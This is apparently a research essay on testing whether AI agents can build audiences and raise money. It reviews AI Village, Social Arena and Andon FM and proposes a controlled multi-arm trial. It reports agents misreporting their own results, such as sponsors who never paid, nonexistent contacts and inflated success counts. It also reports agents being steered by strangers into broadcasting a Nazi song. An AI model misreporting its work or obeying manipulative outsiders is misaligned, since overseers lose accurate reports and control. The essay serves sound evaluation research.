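Critics also object that a test of manipulation has to manipulate people, and so causes the harm it is meant to measure. Whether it does depends on the outcome being tested. A test of persuasion can use trivial topics, and changing someone's view of pit bulls is much less serious than the harms in developers' safety frameworks. A test of gaining trust or money has no trivial equivalent, because an agent that wins a stranger's confidence or donation under a false identity has already caused that harm on a small scale.

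### Five alternatives

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled accounts on a live platform | Real users, competition for attention and the platform's own ranking | Reactions to an account that passes as human; the label may attract or repel people |
| Volunteers who opt in | Consent, random assignment and before-and-after measurements | People who would never join; the need to win attention |
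| A private copy of a forum | Control over what everyone sees | Real friendships, reputations and outside events |
| Archived threads | No contact with the public | Any reaction to the new comment |
| An experiment run with the platform | Real users, random assignment and full data on reach | Independence from the company; consent, unless the platform asks for it |

Archived threads are the safest to study but reveal the least about influence. *I understand your perspective* (2026) uses ChangeMyView threads from before 2016, which certainly contain no text by language models. Archives show which human arguments earned deltas, but the original poster can't award one to a new AI reply, so OpenAI's offline test on old threads had to use raters instead. Archives also raise ethical questions, because the people who wrote the posts never agreed to take part in research.

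A private copy of a platform lets researchers see how users react to an agent, but it needs users. If they are volunteers, the test becomes an opt-in study with a smaller and more artificial society. *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025) reports that researchers at the University of Amsterdam filled a simulated network with GPT-4o users instead. One of the researchers acknowledged that this method has biases and limitations. It is a sensible way to check that an agent won't behave very badly when first deployed, but the followers it gains there have no money or votes, and nothing else competes for their attention.

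Labelled accounts seem the best starting point for measuring an audience, because people can decide for themselves whether to follow an AI. If different agents each ran a labelled account, the label couldn't explain differences between their audiences unless it affected some agents more than others. Researchers wouldn't know whether the result was a lower or an upper bound on what an unlabelled account could do, but working with a platform or a forum could help them find out. ChangeMyView's moderators have helped with other studies and told Retraction Watch that they were happy to provide data, especially to researchers who approached them first.

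### Bystanders, money and leftover accounts

Consent from the person an agent replies to doesn't cover everyone else who reads the exchange. The pre-2016 archive contains about 61 comments per post, so one false story could easily reach dozens of commenters and many more people who only read the discussion. Researchers can reduce the problem by banning invented identities, labelling every post and leaving a correction where the original appeared. The ChangeMyView moderators at first locked the AI comments but left them visible so that members could read them in context.

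Some of those readers will be children. Reddit accepts users from the age of 13, and Zurich's rules require parents' written consent for participants aged 11 to 14. The Zurich team's profiling prompt could not flag minors because its youngest age group was 18 to 24 and the only other option for a 15-year-old was "unknown". A live test should exclude minors where the platform can identify them, and otherwise avoid topics and requests unsuitable for them.

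Experiments in which an AI asks for money need stricter rules than those in which it only tries to change opinions. In the persuasion experiments, participants usually gave away a bonus that the researchers had just paid them. An agent on a live platform would ask people for their own money, so donors should know before they pay that they are dealing with an AI in a test, where the money will go and how to get it back. A separate account under human control would make refunds possible. Cryptocurrency is a poor choice, because researchers may have no way to identify an anonymous donor.

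An apology afterwards isn't enough for elections either, because nobody can rerun the vote. Velez and colleagues chose a policy that few politicians were discussing and estimated its effect on a hypothetical ballot. A live agent could do the same and refuse to discuss candidates or measures that are about to go to a vote, but researchers would then learn less about the political risk.

Finally, a successful test leaves behind accounts with followers and a good reputation, which are worth money. Novaknown describes how a company can buy an old Reddit account and a handful of votes to plant a recommendation that chatbots later repeat. When the trial ends, someone has to stop the timer, cancel the agent's access to the account and its funds, tell the followers that they were following an AI agent, and close the account. Researchers should keep the logs and a public copy of the posts, since Reddit's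 removal of the Zurich accounts would otherwise have removed the evidence too.

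## Agents set to win an audience in public, 2025–2026

Three organisations have run trials in which anyone who looked could learn that AI agents were behind the accounts. AI Digest, which explains AI to the public, started AI Village in April 2025. Andon Labs, which tests agents by giving them real businesses to run, put four agents in charge of internet radio stations around the end of 2025. Arcada Labs, a benchmarking startup, launched Social Arena on X in January 2026.

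The agents in these trials had to win over real strangers. Their audiences were mostly small, and much of their support came from people who had heard about the experiment from its organisers or the press. The trials are therefore better evidence of how agents fail than of how many people they could attract.

### Two fundraisers

AI Village is based on a suggestion by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, to give 100 agents a computer each and stream whatever they did. AI Digest started with four agents and put them in a group chat that viewers could join. The agents' first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it.

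In *Season 1 Recap*, Tekofsky, one of the organisers, reports that the agents raised $1,984 in about 60 hours of work, with $1,481 going to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, held a public question-and-answer session, sent a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's o1 tried to build a reputation on Reddit so it could promote the fundraiser there, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot. GPT-4o kept pausing itself, for reasons nobody worked out, and the organisers replaced it on the twelfth day.

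AI Digest also publishes a story of each goal, written by Claude models, and warns that these stories may contain inaccuracies. According to the story for this goal, *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, the most popular tweets were a parody in which mosquito executives panicked about malaria prevention.

In April 2026 AI Digest repeated the fundraiser with much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and raised $510, about a quarter of what the first fundraiser raised. The money came from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, which is also model-written.

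| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Charity | Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Group chat | Open to viewers | Agents only |
| Contact with strangers | Tweets, a press release, a forum post | Unsolicited contact needed an organiser's approval |
| Twitter followers | Hundreds (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Barely 10 (GPT-5.4) |

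In *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to a smaller human following, because people who watched the agents had given most of the money in 2025. The organisers had since closed the chat to humans, so viewers could no longer prod the agents or help them. An AI-run fundraiser was also less novel by then, when many people were using agents at work. Given these changes, the fall does not show that models have become worse at raising money.

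This explanation is plausible, but AI Digest changed too many things between the two years for a comparison to test it. The choice of charity may have mattered too, since the 2025 agents picked one partly for its cost-effectiveness and advertised it on a forum for people who care about that. If Tekofsky is right, the 2025 result is less impressive than it looks, because the agents were asking for money from a crowd that AI Digest had gathered for them.

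The Twitter figures are also hard to interpret, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.4 come from different companies and GPT models did badly on social media in both years. A fairer comparison would have had a new Claude model run the 2026 account.

The 2026 agents spent the first part of their campaign aiming for $232, a figure from one old donation page that they had mistaken for the whole 2025 total. On 10 April, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the post *AI Agents Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders* to ask developers for the last $27. An organiser corrected the mistake four days later, when the agents had raised $300. They raised only $210 more after that, so the low target probably hadn't limited their fundraising. Their donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, had a goal of $5,000 in any case.

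### Fundraising from other agents

The 2026 agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs rather than at people. Tekofsky attributes this to habit, since they had just spent a week talking to agents outside the village. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a different reason in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026). The organisers required prior approval for unsolicited outreach to humans, and several of the team's requests were still pending. The agents therefore used sites where they already had permission to post, some of which were for AI agents.

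An agent's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the rule did exist. According to the model-written summary, the organisers had added a tool for requesting approval, and on the tool's first day a bug lost every request the agents made.

It matters which explanation is right because an agent would probably repeat a habit in another trial, while the approval queue was specific to this one. The organisers had a good reason for the queue, since they didn't want to spam strangers. A malicious operator would have no such queue and might raise more than $510 with the same agents.

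Neither explanation accounts for the amount of posting. ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, had 37 writers, 3,366 posts and 187,460 comments. Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the comments, about 56 for every post. The rule may have sent Opus to ClawPrint, but it didn't make Opus keep commenting there. Writing so many comments looks like a failure of the model's judgement.

Gemini 3.1 Pro identified that agents on these sites were repeating the same conversations, and it noted which threads to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, it kept the sensible advice but replaced the reason with a nonsensical warning that certain threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation".

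The agents also had help from people, even though their chat was only for agents. A supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. Minuteandone also reported broken links and suggested that the team make a game. One of the 17 donors was the person who had verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, so some of the support in 2026 still came from people who already knew the agents.

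### Shirts, a park and a blog

Between the two fundraisers, AI Digest set the agents several other goals that needed an audience. In summer 2025, four agents each opened an online shop through Printful, a company that prints goods to order, and competed to make the most profit. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reproduces the organiser's final count, which differs sharply from the model-written summary of the contest, *Create your own merch store*.

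| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders (organiser's count) | Orders (model-written summary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | 0, with no product ever on sale |

The errors in the last column match what the agents believed. In *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes that it had thought its shop was "a ghost town". The model that wrote the summary presumably read the agents' messages and repeated their mistakes, so figures that appear only in such summaries may be wrong.

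The order counts don't separate customers whom the agents attracted from viewers who wanted to support the project. One viewer bought a shirt they couldn't wear because it came only in extra-small, which is closer to a donation than a sale. Viewers also solved CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) for some of the agents, so they did some of the agents' work as well as buying from them.

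In May and June 2025 the agents tried to gather 100 people in person to celebrate a story they had written. Twenty-three people came to a park in San Francisco, according to AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*. This is arguably the best result in AI Village, since going to a park takes much more effort than following an account. But some of the 23 may have come because they already followed the project.

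People with no connection to AI Village were less responsive. During a goal to reduce global poverty, the agents emailed more than 50 charities and got no replies, according to a model-written summary in AI Digest's timeline. An unknown human might have done no better. If each cold email had a 2% chance of a reply, 50 of them would get no replies about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). In another goal, the agents needed 126 people for a psychology experiment and recruited 39. They then discovered that they had forgotten to build in the differences between conditions that the experiment was meant to test.

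In November 2025, the organisers set the goal closest to ordinary audience-building. They told each agent to start a blog on the newsletter site Substack, respond to other bloggers and find its own readers. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) describes a few thoughtful human readers but gives no subscriber counts. The agents also ran a campaign of comments on other people's blogs about data. The model-written summary reports a "100% success rate" over 50 comments, but this counts a comment as a success if it appeared on the page, whether or not it brought a new reader.

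### Five models on X

Social Arena gives a cleaner comparison between models than AI Village. Arcada Labs gave five models the same system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else. Each model also had the same hourly routine of checking trends and its own latest figures, doing some research, and choosing whether to post, reply, like or share.

In the early snapshot that The Decoder reported, Claude Opus 4.5 had 86,000 views and GPT 5.2 had 83,000. Gemini 3 Pro, the Chinese model GLM 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast had far fewer, although Grok had the most followers, with 76. The winner of the 2011 Socialbots contest had about that many followers after a day.

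Every agent got the same prompt, so differences in instructions can't explain the ranking, but the subjects the agents chose might. Claude posted mostly about sport, GPT about animal behaviour, Grok about Elon Musk and space travel, and Gemini about technical questions in AI. Sport presumably has a larger audience on X than technical AI does. Choosing a popular subject is part of the skill, but an operator could specify one with an extra line in the prompt, so Gemini's low count is weak evidence of how well it would do if told to write about football.

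The hourly feedback probably also makes luck more important. Suppose two identical agents each try a post about sport and a post about science. One happens to do well with sport and the other with science. Both then post more about whatever worked, and a month later they seem to have different tastes and have audiences of different sizes. The feedback is realistic, since human users watch their figures too, but it allows the effects of luck in the first week to last. Claude's lead over GPT was only 3,000 views, which a single moderately popular post could produce.

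The contest also has no human account or simple script running under the same conditions, so it can rank the five agents but can't show whether any of them is good at winning an audience.

### Four radio stations

In a project called Andon FM, Andon Labs gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok an internet radio station each, with $20 and instructions to develop a radio personality and turn a profit. The agents could buy songs, plan the schedule, search the web for news, post on X and manage their own money. They also had to find sponsors.

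For about five months hardly anyone listened. A Business Insider article, excerpted by the radio enthusiasts' site SWLing Post (2026), said Andon Labs had been running the stations "quietly". The only sponsorship deal in this period was Gemini's, with a startup that paid $45 for a month of advertisements. Barrett Media (2026), a trade publication, puts the combined revenue of the four stations at only a few hundred dollars.

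Three of the stations became hard to listen to. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, Gemini started well, but within days it was pairing historical disasters with pop songs. It later used the phrase "Stay in the manifest" in 99% of its broadcasts for 84 days in a row. Grok repeated the same weather message every three minutes, also for 84 days. Claude Haiku 4.5 turned to political activism, spent the rest of its budget on protest songs and said on air that it wanted to stop. GPT stayed calm and competent throughout.

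Andon Labs publicised the stations in May 2026, and thousands of listeners arrived. Shimabukuro (2026), an article written with ChatGPT's help, gives figures for 14 May to 7 July and cites an Andon Labs post. The figures are at least consistent with one another. The four revenues add up to $5,701, which matches the stated total of about $5,700, and Claude's share of the listening comes to the stated 41%.

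| Station's model | Listening hours | Revenue | Revenue per listening hour | Average listeners at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 | 24 cents | 8.6 |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 | 20 cents | 7.5 |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 | 14 cents | 3.3 |
| Grok | 2,400 | $505 | 21 cents | 1.9 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. The period lasted 54 days, or 1,296 hours, so Claude's 11,200 listening hours work out at

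11,200 / 1,296 ≈ 8.6 listeners at a time.

All four stations together averaged about 21. Andon Labs paused Grok's station at some point because its output had become very bad, which lowers Grok's average. Thousands of people tried the stations, but most can't have stayed long. Claude's station had the longest average session, at 18.5 minutes.

Revenue per listening hour is a rough measure of how well an agent turns attention into money. Claude leads here too, but Claude, Grok and Gemini are within four cents of each other, and the totals are small enough for one customer to change the order. If one sponsor had paid $200 of Grok's $505, Grok would have earned 13 cents per hour without that sponsor and finished last. The totals also mix different kinds of payment. One listener paid Grok a dollar, and Grok treated them as a major sponsor, mentioning them 131 times.

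None of these figures is profit in the usual sense, because they leave out what it costs to run the models.

### What the publicity contributed

The stations earned about $106 a day between 14 May and 7 July, after the launch. If the "few hundred dollars" they earned over the previous five months was $300, they had been earning about $2 a day, so daily revenue rose roughly fiftyfold.

Andon Labs made other changes around the same time. Claude's station had switched to a stronger model, Opus 4.7, in April, and Grok's switched to a newer version in May. The company also moved the stations to a better harness, which it already used for a shop and a café, and gave listeners a telephone line. Any of these changes could have made the stations more attractive to existing listeners, but there were almost none. The new harness could have brought in new listeners only if the agents had used it to advertise.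 According to Shimabukuro, they could buy advertisements and email people but spent most of their income on more songs. So publicity probably brought in most of the listeners, and the agents' own work mainly affected how long they stayed and what they paid.

Publicity can also distort the ranking of the stations, even though Andon Labs launched them together. Reporters wrote about the strangest behaviour. Gizmodo quoted Gemini's introduction to the song "Timber", which began with a cyclone that killed 500,000 people. A reader might tune in to hear that, or to hear the station whose host had tried to quit, but had less reason to try GPT's, where nothing had gone wrong. GPT finished well behind both. Shimabukuro reports Andon Labs' observation that Claude was warmer and often acknowledged individual listeners, while GPT engaged with them less. That difference may explain the gap equally well.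 Claude's long listening sessions are some evidence that it does, since people who tune in out of curiosity can leave as soon as they are bored.

A total since launch also can't show whether an audience will last. Suppose a station gets 1,000 listening hours on the first day, and the figure then falls by 10% every day. After 54 days its total is

1,000 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁴) / 0.1 ≈ 9,970 hours,

but on the last day it gets only about 4 hours. Another station that gets a steady 185 hours a day ends with almost the same total, 9,990 hours. The second station has an audience, and the first had a launch. Daily figures would distinguish them immediately.

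Novelty usually comes with publicity, but it is a separate problem because it is one reason people care about an agent once they have heard of it. AI Digest still had its livestream and newsletter in 2026, but another AI fundraiser would not have been the first. Andon FM probably benefited from the same curiosity that helped Truth Terminal, so a covert agent with equally good programmes might have had fewer listeners, unless the AI label put off more people than it attracted.

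### Which failures belong to the model?

Many of the agents' failures began with an account they couldn't open or keep. Reddit's automatic filter removed every post o3 tried to make about its shop, and most of the agents ran into CAPTCHAs or login problems on Substack. These are mainly access problems that a human operator could solve in a few minutes by opening the accounts and handing over the passwords, so they are weak evidence about what an agent could do for a political campaign. They are better evidence about whether an agent could earn money on its own. Some of the blocks also reflect what a model is willing to do rather than what it can do. For example, the Claude models in the first fundraiser refused to tick a box declaring "I am not a robot".

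Other obstacles came from the limits of the models, particularly 2025 models, though they looked like limits of access. During the shop contest, Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes trying to get past a "Create store" button that seemed broken, until a viewer explained that the shop's name was too long. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a critical fault to the organisers when it was actually trying to sell shirts for less than they cost to print. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents working on a later goal couldn't reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. Tekofsky writes that GPT-5.4 no longer falls asleep or gets stuck in loops as its predecessors did, though it developed a new form of busywork, repeatedly searching the village's history.

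The agents' preference for volume over quality has lasted longer. Claude Opus 4 promoted its shop with more than 25 short articles, some of which contained suspiciously exact statistics about when customers placed their orders. In May 2026, AI Digest set a goal called *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026), asking for quality instead of quantity and between 1 and 10 videos per channel. Several agents took 10 as the target and reached it on the first day. Tekofsky told them that this was the opposite of the goal and limited them to one upload a day.

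The instructions can't be the main cause, because the organisers had explicitly asked for quality. A more likely explanation is that an agent can count its videos immediately but has to wait days to find out whether anyone liked them, so it tries to increase the count. Stating a maximum of 10 may have made this worse. According to the model-written summary, many of the agents improved after the correction and began reviewing each other's work in detail, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had still published more than 40 videos by the fifth day. GPT-5.5 published nothing all week because it couldn't check the sound.

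The most successful video that the summary mentions, by Claude Opus 4.5, had 76 views. This is almost no evidence of how well the agents can find viewers, because the organisers had told them not to promote their videos.

Agents drift from their goal for more than one reason. In the Substack trial, o3 needed help with a faulty configuration file on the programming site GitHub, and several agents abandoned their blogs to join in. (The summary says the detour lasted nine days, but it also dates the problem to days 237 to 239, and the whole goal lasted only twelve days.) Some of the agents later called this gullibility, because helping a colleague had felt more urgent than finding readers. That is a weakness in the models' priorities, but the shared chat also contributed by constantly giving them colleagues to help.

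The radio agents drifted when left running for months with little to respond to. Andon Labs partly blamed its simple harness for the stations' poor business results. Better models helped one station but not another. Claude's station seems to have become more stable with Opus 4.7. After Grok's upgrade, only about 3% of its 5,404 messages contained any speech, although its broadcasts sounded more human than before.

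An audience can also steer an agent. In the shop contest, viewers falsely claimed that squirrel merchandise was booming, and two of the agents designed squirrel products. Listeners to Andon FM persuaded Gemini to change languages and, once, to broadcast a Nazi marching song, for which it later apologised. The models were too credulous, but the harness also fed strangers' messages to the same agent that controlled the shop or station, whereas a human presenter usually has a producer to screen calls. An agent with a large following might therefore end up serving whichever follower is best at manipulating it, rather than its operator or any aim of its own.

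The models' clearest limit is probably their false beliefs about their own results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thank-you email to donors and made up the address to send it to. The agents planning the event in the park relied for a while on a list of 93 email contacts that didn't exist, according to AI Digest's timeline, and Grok announced radio sponsors who had never paid. Such mistakes waste time and can also keep an agent from improving its methods, because it needs to know which ones worked. Social Arena's harness reduces the problem by giving each agent its real figures every hour. In the shop contest, the agents had to look up their own sales, and o3 believed it had no orders when it had eight.

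## How to design a controlled trial

Social Arena gave each model one account, and Andon FM gave each model one radio station. A model that finishes first may be the best at attracting people, or it may have been lucky that a few early followers told their friends. Running each model on many accounts or stations would show how much of the gap between models is luck. Three sociologists did something very similar with pop songs twenty years before these trials.

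### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) brought 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, to a site called Music Lab. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and software split this second group at random among eight "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and visitors in a world saw only the counts from that world.

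Downloads by the visitors who saw no counts measure a song's quality, meaning how much this crowd liked it when nobody could copy anybody else. Quality was only loosely related to success in the eight worlds. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues took a song's share of the downloads in each world and averaged the differences between all pairs of worlds. If a song had 2% of the downloads in one world, 5% in another and 11% in a third, the differences would be 3, 6 and 9 points, and the average 6. Songs' shares differed more between worlds when visitors could see the download counts. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of at random, and success became more unequal and harder to predict.

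Most social media feeds resemble the second experiment, since platforms tend to show a post to more people once it gets reactions. Salganik and colleagues also expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and press coverage. Unlike a song, an agent can post hundreds of times and learn from the results, so some of the luck should average out. But early luck also has lasting effects, because the followers an account gains in its first week see its later posts.

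### What one account can show

A single account reveals little about how well an agent can build an audience, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose many copies of one agent each run an account for a month, and the natural logarithms of their follower counts have a standard deviation of 1.5. (Logarithms suit follower counts because audiences tend to grow by multiplication.) If the median is 50 followers, about two thirds of the accounts will have between 11 and 224. The figure of 1.5 is a guess, and measuring it would require a trial with many copies.

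If two identical agents run one account each, the chance that one finishes with at least twice as many followers as the other is about 74%, and the chance that it finishes with at least ten times as many is about 28%. If one agent is twice as good as the other, it has only a 63% chance of finishing ahead, compared with 50% if they were equally good.

Famous accounts are an even worse guide. Among 74 identical accounts, there is a 50% chance that the luckiest has more than 34 times the median. Someone who heard only about that account would badly overestimate the agent, and people mostly hear only about successes.

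### Four ways to run an account

A trial meant to settle attribution needs accounts that differ only in who or what runs them. Four arms would cover most of the explanations earlier cases left open.

| Arm | Who chooses the posts | What a comparison with the agent alone measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | The agent, after people set it up | |
| Agent with human approval | The agent writes drafts, and a person accepts or rejects them | How much human taste adds |
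| Person | A hired person without AI help | Whether the agent is better than labour anyone can already buy |
| Simple script | A program that, for example, posts headlines on a schedule | How much of the audience comes merely from being active |

In the approval arm, the rules have to fix how many drafts the person sees for each post, since selection alone can greatly improve an account's results. The person should not edit the drafts, and the organisers should keep the rejected ones to check later whether they were worse than the approved ones.

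The person arm is supposed to have the same time and money as the agent, but an agent can work all night for a few dollars. If it costs $5 a day to run, the same money buys 12 minutes from someone who earns $25 an hour. A reasonable compromise is to give both arms the same number of days and the same advertising budget, pay each person for one hour a day, and report followers per dollar as well as followers per account. Each account also needs its own person, because if one talented writer ran them all, that writer's talent would look like an advantage of people in general. With 74 people working for 30 days, the wages alone would come to

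74 × 30 × $25 = $55,500.

All four arms should follow the platform's current rules, including any ban on trading follows. Otherwise the trial would mostly measure willingness to break the rules.

Software should assign accounts to arms at random and draw their names, languages and starting times from the same lists for every arm. Otherwise, one arm's accounts may be older than another's, as they were in the Twitter experiment by Freitas and colleagues. The analysis should include suspended accounts and count whatever followers they have left, because suspension is one way an agent can fail.

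Deciding whether to assign topics is harder, because picking a popular topic is part of the skill being measured. A factorial design could measure how much topic choice matters by assigning topics at random to half the accounts in each arm and leaving the choice open for the other half.

Every account should also have the same label, such as a notice that the account belongs to a study and may be run by an AI, which is true of all four arms. A label that said "Run by an AI" would be false for the accounts run by people.

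### Silence, records and real followers

The organisers should announce nothing until the last account has stopped, so that publicity doesn't affect the results. They can deposit the plan with a registry that keeps it sealed until then. The notice on each account can link to a page about the study, but that page shouldn't list the accounts. If a journalist finds an account, the organisers should record the date and report the results both up to that day and for the whole period.

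The logs should include the exact versions of the model and harness, and a timestamped record of every instruction, draft, tool call and human action. The organisers could publish a hash of each day's records, as TEE_HEE's builders did for their software, to show that nobody edited the logs later. Outsiders could then check whether a post came from the agent, which nobody has been able to do for Truth Terminal or most of Moltbook.

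Raw follower counts can rank the arms in the wrong order, since some accounts attract more bots than others. For example, if 25% of a script's 120 followers are people and 75% of an agent's 80 followers are, the script has more followers overall but only 30 human followers to the agent's 60. To estimate the share of humans, reviewers could examine a random sample of followers from each arm without knowing which arm they came from. With 200 followers per arm, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. However, AI-run profiles can now look very human, so reviewers will miss some unless the platform helps.

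After the accounts stop posting, the organisers should wait about a month, count the remaining followers, and publish one more post to see how many respond. Attention can stop as soon as the activity does, as it did for the empty profile on aNobii. A following that disappears this way may still be harmful, because an agent can post indefinitely at little cost. But if followers return after a month of silence, the account has something closer to standing in a community.

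### How many accounts?

The usual formula for the number of accounts in each arm is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of log followers among accounts in the same arm, and δ is the difference in log followers between arms that the trial should be able to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the arms are equal. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ.

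To detect a doubling, δ is the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. With the invented σ of 1.5,

n = 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 0.48 ≈ 74,

or 296 accounts for four arms. The answer depends heavily on both assumptions, as this table of accounts per arm shows.

| Spread between identical accounts (σ) | To detect 50% more followers | To detect twice as many | To detect three times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96 | 33 | 13 |
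| 1.5 | 215 | 74 | 30 |
| 2.0 | 382 | 131 | 52 |

A small pilot with 20 or so accounts would give a rough value for σ before anyone paid for the full trial.

These figures are for a single comparison. A trial that compares the agent with each of the other three arms has three chances of a false positive, and a simple correction for this raises the requirement from 74 accounts per arm to nearly 100. Some accounts will end with no followers, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the organisers should add one to every follower count before taking logarithms. More posts per account can't substitute for more accounts, because an account's posts all depend on the same early luck and the same followers.

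### A threshold before the results

The organisers should write down in advance what result would count as dangerous, because almost any outcome can look alarming or reassuring if someone chooses the measure after seeing the results. The threshold should depend on the route to harm.

For money, a natural threshold is the point at which strangers pay a typical account more than the agent costs to run, since the agent could then pay for another copy of itself. For helpers, the measure could be the share of accounts that get at least one person to do a harmless task offline. For politics, the most important measure is how much better the approval arm does than the person arm, because this difference shows how much an agent adds to what an operator could do alone.

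The rule also has to cover unclear evidence. With 74 accounts per arm and a σ of 1.5, the margin of error on the ratio between two arms is a factor of about 1.6. If agents and people get equal measured results, the agents' true result could be anywhere from 38% lower to 62% higher than people's. Finding no significant difference would therefore be a poor reason to call the agent safe. A stricter rule would declare the agent below the threshold only if the whole range within the margin of error is below it.

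Rare successes need their own limit. If none of 74 accounts gets 10,000 followers, the true rate of such successes could still be as high as 4%, because

0.96⁷⁴ ≈ 5%.

Someone who opened 1,000 accounts might end up with 40 large audiences. The typical account matters for judging an agent's skill, but an attacker can keep the best accounts and abandon the rest.

### Accounts that share an audience

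Music Lab kept its worlds separate, so a download in one could not affect another. On a live platform, 296 new accounts would share one world and may compete for the same people, a problem statisticians call interference.

Competition between agents and scripts for the same followers can produce a misleading difference in a trial. If 1,200 chess fans will each follow exactly one new chess account, ten scripts with no rivals would get 120 followers each, and so would ten agents. If all 20 run at once and people prefer the agents two to one, the agents get 80 followers each and the scripts get 40. The trial would show agents attracting twice the audience, although an operator who replaced ten scripts with ten agents would have gained no followers.

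Interference can also hide a real difference. A good agent might get more people interested in chess, and the platform might then recommend the scripts to them. Seventy-four copies of one model may make the same jokes, so each copy seems less original than it would alone.

One remedy is to assign whole communities to an arm, so that chess gets only agents and gardening gets only scripts. This costs some precision, because accounts in the same community tend to do well or badly together. With m accounts per community and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of accounts has to grow by a factor of

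1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five accounts per community and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so each arm would need about 104 accounts in 21 communities. The organisers should stop their accounts from following or replying to one another, and would probably need the platform's permission to run so many accounts.

### Drawing out what a model can do

An agent with a one-line prompt and a crude harness may attract nobody, even if the same model could attract thousands after a week of work on its setup. Real operators, unlike evaluators, have a financial reason to keep improving a setup that doesn't work.

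The organisers could begin with a development period during which a team adjusts the agent's prompt, tools and memory on separate practice accounts. The team would record its hours and spending, then freeze the setup before the trial. If a second week of adjustments still doubles the agent's following, the agent is not close to its limit and the trial result is a lower bound. The result is more likely to be near that limit if several more weeks of work bring no improvement.

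The organisers should also consider this effort when deciding how much of the result to credit to the agent. An agent that needs six engineers to win 500 followers isn't really building an audience on its own, so the people and the script it is compared with should get some preparation too. However much preparation it gets, an honest, labelled agent can't try the methods that a dishonest operator would use, so the organisers should report the result as what the model achieved within the rules.

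### What platforms can add

A platform could remove much of the luck by controlling who sees each account. It might show posts from each arm to randomly chosen users and count how many follow. Suppose 0.1% of people follow a script and the trial should detect an agent that gets 0.2%. The number of people needed per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 23,500,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two follow rates. That is very few people for a large platform. (The formula treats each person's choice as independent, so the posts should come from many accounts.) But this test measures only how a post appeals to people who see it. It leaves out sharing, which is how most very large audiences grow, so it would complement the four-arm trial rather than replace it.

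Two studies of the Chinese platform Weibo come fairly close to this kind of evidence, although the researchers mostly had to work with public data. The first, *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* (Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov, 2025), examines CommentRobot, a bot that Weibo runs to comment on users' posts. Users could request a comment by tagging the bot, but it could not keep up and answered about 40% of requests. The unanswered posts therefore provide a comparison group of users who also wanted a comment.

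INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) reports that posts with a bot comment got 23% more comments and 11% more likes, based on more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users. Much of the extra discussion was between humans. Users who received bot comments did not post more overall, but they wrote more posts involving the bot.

The bot favoured less active users, so it didn't answer at random. Gao and colleagues adjusted for such differences and also ran a randomised experiment in which 348 Weibo users saw a post with a bot's comment, a human's comment or no comment. Gies Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025) reports that both kinds of comment increased engagement, with no significant difference between them. However, with about 116 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences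 of at least 0.37 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for human comments.

The second study is about keeping an audience. In 2024 Weibo offered leading influencers an agent that answers comments from their accounts, with a tag marking each reply as AI. The influencers neither wrote nor approved the replies. *When Influencers Delegate Replies* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues) compared commenters who received an AI reply with commenters who received none. *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?* (Levitt, 2026) reports that there were 225 influencers and that about 5% of comments got an AI reply.

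They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes rather than levels. If people who got a reply went from commenting on 0.30 posts a day to 0.45, and the others went from 0.30 to 0.34, the estimated effect would be

(0.45 − 0.30) − (0.34 − 0.30) = 0.11 posts a day.

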